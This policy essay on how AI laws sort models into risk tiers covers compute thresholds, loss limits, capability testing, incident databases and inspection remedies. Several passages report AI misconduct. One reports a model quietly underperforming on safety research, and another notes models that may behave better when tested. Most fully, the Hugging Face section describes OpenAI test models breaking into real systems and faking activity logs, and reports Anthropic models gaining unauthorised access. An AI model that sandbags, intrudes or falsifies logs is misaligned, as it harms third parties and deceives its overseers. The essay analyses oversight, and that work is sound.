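Fewer models may be subject to the law than these counts include. Some developers will release a model only in China, for example, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. On the other hand, the forecast ignores the duties that companies may acquire by modifying someone else's model. There may also be fewer models above 10^26 than forecast, because the forecast relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which Anthropic says have been too high for its models. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into their largest runs.

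Even so, a fixed threshold can make both kinds of error more often over time, as efficient developers produce dangerous abilities below it and more unremarkable models exceed it. How many of those unremarkable models are over-classified depends on what counts as dangerous. If any model that can help to build a biological weapon is dangerous, few of the 81 will be harmless, because better algorithms will probably make a 10^26 model in 2028 more dangerous than one from 2024. If a model is dangerous only when it adds to what people can already get elsewhere, many of the 81 will add very little. The second definition is more plausible for abilities that defenders can prepare for, such as finding common software flaws, than for help with a weapon that has no good defence.

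Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, so regulators could plan their staffing. But the threshold would rise whenever someone paid for a bigger run, and efficient models would fall below it sooner.

### Arguments about moving the line

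According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for large developers should fall to 10^25 FLOP. This would bring more of its own models, and probably many of its competitors', under the law. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, so legislators would soon have to consider another cut.

The investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the same figure in October 2026, when a federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Washington. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. The forecast of 165 models gives him some support, as does the price,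 since a well-funded start-up can find $14 million for a training run much more easily than $140 million. But one company can release many models, so the 165 may come from only a few dozen developers, far fewer than most of Silicon Valley.

A compute threshold protects small developers, and a higher one protects more of them. A revenue test protects them more directly. If Congress applied a threshold of 10^25 only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a start-up could cross it without taking on the main duties. That would answer most of Sacks's objection. But revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most powerful model in the country and still count as small.

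In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted them, a developer below the threshold would still have some duties, so a mistake about its tier would matter less. The proposal would also strengthen Sacks's complaint about small companies.

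### Pretraining loss as a substitute

Compute measures what goes into a model, so it becomes a worse proxy as efficiency improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers look instead at a result of training, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

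Pachocki wanted developers to agree on voluntary limits on progress, based partly on loss, and to stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models better. A legislature could use the same loss figure as a tier boundary. According to 机器之心's summary of the advantages Pachocki sees, loss reflects a broad range of abilities, doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

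Kaplan finds loss excellent for research but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The capability scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
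|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, whose capability score was 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Recent data make the relationship between loss and capability look even less stable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the growth in their capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

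Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily inflate a model's loss. They could change how they finish pretraining, for example, or use a different training objective, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, because that text contains the letter, and so could stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

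The third objection is that a limit would encourage developers to take smaller pretrained models and put them through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task properly. In support, Kaplan gives misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fell steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

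The first two objections are stronger, and Pachocki had already conceded the first. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki also acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures it on text from its own code, so its figure of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 are not on the same scale. A regulator would need to test every developer's models on the same text, and no developer could be able to train on it. Compute totals do at least include reinforcement learning, although an operation used there may add more ability than one used in pretraining.

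### How companies assign capability levels

Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. Companies already assign their own tiers by testing. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer usually starts by specifying, before testing, an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. It can't test this ability directly, so it chooses tasks that would be necessary steps and decides what result would count as a warning.

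Developers generally begin with cheap tests, such as written questions about laboratory methods. If a model does badly, the developer can place it in the lower tier with little further work. A good result is harder to interpret, because someone who can answer questions about a weapon may still be unable to build one. The developer then has to run a more realistic test or assume that the model has the dangerous capability, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating for cybersecurity.

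One realistic test asks two groups of novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, with only one group given the model. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. Such trials are expensive, so they tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 10% to 20%. With 50 people in each group, the trial has less than a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant difference, so a company that treated the absence of significance as proof of safety would usually put this model in the lower tier.

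In California the two methods work in sequence, because SB 53 requires capability thresholds only for models above the compute line. A dangerous model can therefore be missed at either stage. If the compute line captured 80% of dangerous models and tests detected 80% of those, developers would identify 64% of all dangerous models. Many companies also test models below the line, though the law doesn't require it.

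### How a test can understate ability

A test measures what a model did under particular conditions, while a capability level is supposed to reflect what someone could get it to do, and the difference can be large. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecasts results on the same benchmarks with and without extra work on the tools, prompts and supporting software around the model. The simpler set-up gives the more conservative forecast. A company that tests a model with basic tools may find it safe, but users may build better tools within months of its release, which would make the original classification a drift error.

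Differences in test settings also affect comparisons between companies. In Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available ones, so the three-point gap may partly reflect the settings. If a regulator set a tier boundary at 178, the two models could land in different tiers only because they were tested with different settings.

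A capability test can also miss a dangerous ability if the tester allows too few attempts. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 2% of its tries. A tester who lets it try ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who lets it try 200 times has a 98% chance. The attacker's figure is the relevant one if the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked and can fail without being caught.

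Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a benchmark can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how far past it the model is. This is a particular problem for scales with several tiers, because models in the second and fourth tiers could both get near-perfect scores.

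Tests can overstate ability as well. A model may have seen the questions during training, or a simulated network may lack the staff and alarms that would stop a real attack. For these reasons, companies that assume the worst will put some models in too high a tier. Those models usually get extra safeguards and a slower release, which a company can reverse if better tests show that the model is less able than it seemed.

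Most of these errors can arise even when a model does its best, but it is no longer safe to assume that it will. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. That wasn't a capability test, so it doesn't show that any model has been placed in a lower tier by underperforming. But a model that recognised a test and held back would receive the same low score as one that lacked the ability. To tell them apart, the developer would need other evidence, such as the model's results on similar tasks outside the test.

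## In which tiers have AI harms occurred so far?

Compute totals and test scores are forecasts of what a model might do. By late 2026, thousands of reported AI incidents could also be compared with the tiers. Most seem to involve systems below the EU's high-risk tier, but the counts are weak evidence. Three cases from 2026 show more clearly what each tier required: an intrusion by OpenAI models that were probably in California's top tier, lawsuits over a chatbot with light duties in the EU, and apps that went from light duties to a ban.

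### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, and one was more powerful than any model it had released.

OpenAI published this voluntarily. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He didn't say which threshold he meant. The law could have excluded the incident because of the type of harm, because the models were still being tested, or because they didn't count as frontier models.

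SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Harm or risk required | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
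| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions for the Institute for Law and AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The intrusion caused no physical injury and limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have just used every available means to finish a task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

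Evidence that emerged after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the condition about catastrophic risk still applies, and it is partly circular. A developer must file a report only if it decides that an incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe, yet that report could help the state decide the same thing.

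The stage of use is a weaker explanation. The statute excludes tests only in its deception category, and only if they are designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also covers internal use, since the state's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with it.

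The definition of a frontier model, which depends on the 10^26 FLOP line, is harder to rule out. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She didn't separate the compute threshold from the harm thresholds, and outside estimates had already put two released models above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. When she listed the possible thresholds for Snow, he said only that his office was still evaluating them. But his office had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the incidents, which suggests it thought the law covered them.

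The type of harm is therefore the best-supported explanation. Legislators chose this limit deliberately. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they narrowed some incident categories to events that actually result in harm. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

If the models exceeded the compute line, they were already in California's top tier when they broke into Hugging Face, and that tier's duties didn't prevent the intrusion. The case is poor evidence that the models' tier was too low, but better evidence of a rule error in a second sorting, which separates incidents developers must report from those they may keep to themselves.

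### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

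Extending the law to earlier stages would not by itself have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. The proposal's new kind of incident is more useful, because it doesn't depend on death, injury or enormous financial loss. Explicit wording about training could still help. The statute defines a frontier model by the compute already used to train it, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model doesn't yet qualify.

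OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before it asked California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, as saying that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. A company's motive for proposing a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule would work.

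The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to do.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

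These are allegations under American law, but the same kind of product is available in Europe. The rules for AI systems there mainly require the provider of a general chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, unless the provider markets it for a listed high-risk use. The list does not include companionship or emotional support. Software intended for diagnosis may be high-risk as a medical device, but a general chatbot that happens to answer a health question probably isn't.

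If the allegations are true, the duty to disclose would have done little to prevent the harm. Someone who knows she is talking to a machine can still believe it or follow its advice. The high-risk duties are more relevant, because the provider's risk assessment must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Those duties might have led OpenAI to find problems earlier, though the company could also have done the assessment and judged its existing protections sufficient.

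In the EU, duties on the underlying model may also apply, in addition to those set by the chatbot's tier. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for making language-model applications accountable, notes that providers of models with systemic risk must test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so a European case like those in the complaints might have to be reported even though the chatbot's tier carries light duties.

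The lawsuits can't yet settle whether that arrangement puts chatbots in too low a tier. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whether or not the chatbot affects them. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year. About 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Another 90 deaths caused by the chatbot would be a terrible record for any product, but they would raise the total by only 1%, which would be very hard to see in the overall figures.

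A count of users who died is therefore weak evidence, and their conversations with the chatbot are better. A conversation in which a chatbot helps someone plan a suicide would show a dangerous failure, though a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's help contributed to the death. To judge whether chatbots are in the right tier, a regulator would also need to know how often such conversations occur and whether the high-risk duties would reduce them.

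### Nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image. The original AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 according to the Council of the European Union, didn't ban these apps by name or include making images among the high-risk uses in Annex III. An ordinary nudification app therefore fell under the transparency duties in Article 50, which applied from 2 August 2026 at the earliest. Its provider had to mark the output as artificial in a form that software could detect.

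Deployers who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the images are artificial. But the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who made a fake nude of a classmate had no duty under the Act to label it. National criminal law on sexual images of children could still apply to him, but authorities usually enforce it after someone has made the image.

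A label is also a poor remedy for this harm, because a fake nude can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Labels help when the danger is that people will believe a false image, as with a fake video of a politician.

The EU banned nudification apps by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026), 28 months after the original Act entered into force.

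The European Parliament and the member states had to agree on this amendment because the list of prohibited practices is in the Act itself. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III through a delegated act, which is simpler than passing a new law.

This is the clearest rule error of the three cases, because the original Act only required providers to mark their images. The legislators' decision isn't an independent measure of the danger, since legislators can overreact too, but there are good reasons to agree with it. The harm is the product's main purpose rather than an occasional malfunction, and the duties in the lower tier did almost nothing to prevent it.

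The ban will be easiest to apply to apps that advertise what they do. It will be harder to decide how much a provider of a general image generator must do to stop users from making the same pictures.

### Incident databases and the EU's tiers

Three cases can't show which tier most harms fall in. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is the best-known attempt to count harms by tier. It assigns EU tiers to entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from submitted reports. Its figures have changed between versions.

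| EU tier | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (prohibited) | 3% | 5% |
| High-risk | 35% | 26% |
| Limited or minimal (the remainder) | 62% | 69% |

If every incident received a tier, nearly seven in ten incidents in the later version involved systems below the high-risk tier. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. These systems are generally subject to transparency duties.

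The fall in the high-risk share could reflect a change in the incidents or in how the tracker sorts them. If an early version held 1,000 incidents, 350 of them high-risk, it would take 346 new incidents, none of them high-risk, to bring the share down to 26%. A surge of deepfakes could explain much of the fall, but so could a change in the classification software.

The AI Incident Database describes a language-model tool that places each incident in one of the four EU tiers and rates its severity in ten categories, from physical harm to privacy. The ratings are comparable only within a category, so researchers can't add them up to find which tier has produced the most serious harm overall. The MIT AI Risk Repository also warns users that a language model produced the data from reports that members of the public and experts chose to submit.

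*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can do this on a larger dataset. It used software to find reports of AI incidents in about 683 million news items, most of them in English or Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. A language model suggested labels, including an EU tier, for 2,285 of these incidents, and two experts reviewed each one. The experts' agreement was fairly high, at 0.74 out of 1, though seeing the same suggestions may have made them agree more often.

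The researchers trained several models on 80% of the reviewed incidents and tested them on the rest. The model they chose to label the whole dataset matched the experts' tier only 54% of the time, compared with 80% for whether a person or an AI system had caused the incident. If its accuracy on the tiers was the same across the dataset, about 25,000 of the 54,386 incidents have the wrong tier. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels for aggregate analysis rather than for judging individual incidents, but the share of incidents in each tier can also be wrong if the model puts too many in some tiers and too few in others.

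The main difficulty is that an EU tier depends largely on what the provider meant the system to do, while an incident report describes what happened. Better software would not remove this difficulty. If a criminal uses an ordinary voice generator to imitate a company's director and steal money, the generator may be subject only to transparency duties, but a language model classifying the incident could easily label the generator an unacceptable risk. About half of the incidents in the MIT tracker were intentional, so this mistake could be common.

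Missing details also make the systems themselves harder to classify. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of 628 German AI start-ups, found that missing details limited automated classification and complicated human review. News stories usually give even less detail about a product's intended purpose than the company's own material.

### How many systems are in each tier?

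Even perfect labels would not show which tier is most dangerous, because nobody knows how many systems each tier contains. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database September 2024* (2024) is a partial substitute for those counts. It classified almost three in ten of 641 AI use cases as high-risk and could not clearly classify about one in ten. But the use cases were selected examples, not a census of the systems in use.

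The choice of denominator can reverse the result. The table below leaves out prohibited systems and uses the later MIT figures, in which 26% of incidents were high-risk and 69% were in the lower tiers.

| Assumed share of systems that are high-risk | Incidents per high-risk system, compared with a lower-tier system |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 times as many |
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 5% | 7.2 times as many |

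Given the same incidents, the high-risk tier seems useless at picking out the systems that go wrong if 30% of systems are in it, but rather good if 5% are.

The number of systems is also a crude measure of exposure. ChatGPT and a small firm's recruitment tool would each count as one system, although ChatGPT has far more users and therefore many more opportunities to cause harm. The number of uses would be a better denominator, but a regulator would have to get it from the providers.

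### Which harms go unreported?

News coverage also distorts the comparison between tiers. A deepfake of a celebrity is public from the start, while a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used hiring software, so the databases probably miss a larger share of the harms in the high-risk tier.

Databases can also count the same incident more than once. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it can split an incident into several entries when journalists return to the story. In a test, RiskNet's grouping method turned 351 real incidents into 476. A looser method instead merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

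According to the framework, under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound is useful for estimating total harms, but not for comparing tiers, because the share of harms recorded may differ between them. Suppose a database records 60 of 100 harms from lower-tier systems and 20 of 100 from high-risk systems. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but they make the lower tier look three times as harmful when each tier caused 100 harms.

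Accidents inside AI companies are especially easy to miss. Only 2% of the incidents in the tracker occurred before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that one non-frontier model was involved. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents with such models.

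California will publish its first annual summary of reported critical safety incidents in 2027. The summary will be anonymized and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may not be able to match an incident to a model or its tier. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, the state does not have to include another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

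## Which remedies from inspection would work for AI tiers?

Six of the remedies that regulators of older hazards have used for misclassification might suit AI: random checks of the low tier, outside checks on self-classification, new ratings after incidents or changes, regular revision of the criteria, minimum duties for everyone, and an automatic high rating wherever a failure would be catastrophic. AI law already includes each of these, at least in a limited form. How well they would work depends partly on how an AI system differs from a factory or a school.

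### AI systems and inspected sites

A tester who finds a fault in a language model learns something about every application that runs on it, whereas an inspector who visits a factory learns only about that factory. One good test can therefore protect thousands of customers. But sharing a model also makes failures harder to foresee from past incidents. Suppose 2,000 applications each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If they fail independently, about 20 fail each year and the regulator soon notices. If the fault can only come from a model they all share, all 2,000 fail together in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none fail in the other years. The regulator would then have about a 90% chance of seeing ten years in a row without a failure.

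A model also has many uses, and testing it won't show whether a university uses it to comment on practice essays or to decide who passes. A system's rating may go out of date quickly too, because a software company can replace the model behind its product overnight for every customer, whereas a dam owner needs months to alter a spillway.

The great advantage of AI is that testers can examine the same system repeatedly. Officials at the US Internal Revenue Service, by contrast, say they struggle to validate their estimates of what examiners miss because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. An AI authority could give one system to two teams that don't know each other's results, or put the same question to it 30,000 times. Repetition helps less when the harm depends on how people react to the software over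 months.

### Random checks of the low tier

Random checks can expose rule, application and drift errors if the inspector looks for danger rather than only checking that the paperwork matches the tier. The IRS chooses many of its audits with a risk score, but it also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. As Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the IRS trains the score on the random audits, not on the audits that the score selected.

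The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted yield raised a lot of money, but it gave a badly biased estimate of how much tax the population under-reported. Adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

Random audits can also help repair a score that burdens the wrong people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency doesn't know taxpayers' race. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, the researchers looked for causes by building their own prediction model from random audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, and comparing four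 ways of selecting returns. They couldn't have relied on ordinary audits for this, because the IRS had selected those using the method under suspicion.

Random checks are much less effective at making firms behave better. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better, and the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves.

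When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to pollute most could receive ten visits. The researchers used the experiment to model these choices. In their simulations, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, so officials' judgement was worth keeping. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

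These results suggest using random visits mainly to learn and visits chosen by officials mainly to enforce. If a random visit reduces pollution a third as much as a chosen one, an agency that makes a tenth of its visits at random reduces pollution about 7% less than if it chose them all. The real loss may be smaller, since officials would presumably drop their least promising visits first. The case for random visits is stronger for AI, at least at the start, because an authority that has never inspected a high-risk system has little experience to guide its choices.

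### How many checks are enough?

A regulator that checks hundreds of low-tier systems at random and finds nothing wrong can still put an upper bound on the share that is hazardous. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the hazardous systems is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact upper bound derived in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

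| Random checks, none finding a hazard | Upper bound on the share of hazardous systems (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the earlier example of 10,000 AI systems, the low tier held 8,930 systems, 20 of them hazardous. A regulator that made 300 random checks in that tier would find none of the 20 about half the time. If it found none, it could be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the tier, or about 89 systems, was hazardous. That would be useful if critics claimed that the tier was full of dangerous products, but the regulator would still know very little about whether it contained one system that could kill thousands of people. Bounding the share at 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks, more than three times the number of systems in the tier, so the regulator might as well inspect them all. The IRS, with far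 more staff than any AI authority, sampled only 1,500 returns from across the population for tax year 2021.

The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise a hazard when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a finding of zero events means little until we know how thoroughly the researchers looked. When the IRS adjusted its random audits for what examiners had probably missed, its estimate of individual under-reporting rose from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If AI inspectors also missed about half of the hazards, 300 clean checks would put the upper bound on the share of hazardous systems at 2% instead of 1%. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why the adjustment was so large, so the exact size of the correction is uncertain.

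Repeated tests of a single system are far cheaper. At one cent each, 30,000 automated tests would cost $300, and if none produced a dangerous answer, they would put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 uses on the failure rate. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Even then, the limit might be too high, since a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day could still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

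A clean sample also describes the applications only as they were on the day inspectors took it. If an update to a widely used model introduces a fault, every sampled application that runs on that model may become hazardous at once.

The AI Act allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, to carry out "appropriate checks" on systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk tier. It doesn't require any of these checks to be random, and it provides no list of minimal-tier systems to sample from. An authority could start with app stores, public procurement records or the customer lists of companies that sell hiring software, but each would miss some systems.

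Random programmes are easy to cut because most of their checks find nothing dramatic. The IRS sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016, which the agency attributes to declining resources. It has since tried to learn more from each audit by grouping returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error, then sampling at random within each group. The IRS had not yet worked out how to judge whether this method was better, and GAO told it to do so. An AI authority could copy the method by sampling unfamiliar uses more heavily.

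### Outside checks on self-classification

Outside checks are meant to catch application errors, including deliberate ones. Hospital bills revealed falls that American nursing homes had left out of their records, and loan defaults showed that German banks' models were too optimistic. In both cases someone could compare the firm's account with information that the firm didn't control.

Article 80 of the EU AI Act covers systems that providers have classified as not high-risk under the exemption in Article 6(3). An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think such a system is high-risk must evaluate it. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk duties and can set a deadline. The provider then has to correct every such system it has made available in the EU, which is a sensible rule for a product that customers have copied thousands of times. The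 provider faces a fine if it doesn't comply in time. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties faces a fine even if it complies in time.

Article 99 of the Act caps the fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. The Digital Omnibus changed the cap to the lower of the two amounts for small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise), according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

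If the high-risk duties cost this company €300,000 and it cared only about money, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 10%. To impose a fine, the authority has to suspect the system, win the argument about its tier and then prove why the provider misclassified it. A provider with an arguable reading of Article 6(3) can claim the exemption and, if it loses, comply a few years late. But heavy fines for honest mistakes would lead cautious providers to put harmless systems in the high-risk tier.

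Raising the chance of detection looks more promising than raising the fine. Providers still have to register exempted systems in the EU database, which the European Union considers crucial for market surveillance. But on the shortened registration form, they no longer have to summarize why they think a system isn't high-risk, so outsiders will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on but not its reasoning.

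Authorities can still ask the provider for the full assessment. They could request 300 at random each year and compare them with the providers' advertising, which would be far cheaper than 300 visits. This check would miss providers that wrongly believe their system isn't on the Annex III list. Article 80 doesn't cover them either, so authorities would have to find them through their general powers.

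When an AI company has built both the application and the model underneath, the AI Office usually takes the national authority's place. Its officials can enter business premises, examine records, order access to a system and appoint outside auditors. They can also charge a company that broke the rules the full cost of enforcement against it. This could matter a good deal if budgets are tight, but the office can recover the money only after it has proved a breach.

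Private auditors could add capacity, as Illinois intends from 2028, but their honesty depends heavily on who hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes another experiment in Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers changed the arrangement to reward accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. A legislature that wants honest audits of AI tiers should consider having the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fund of company fees. Auditors would also need access to internal test results, which AI companies seldom give outsiders in full.

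### New ratings after incidents and changes

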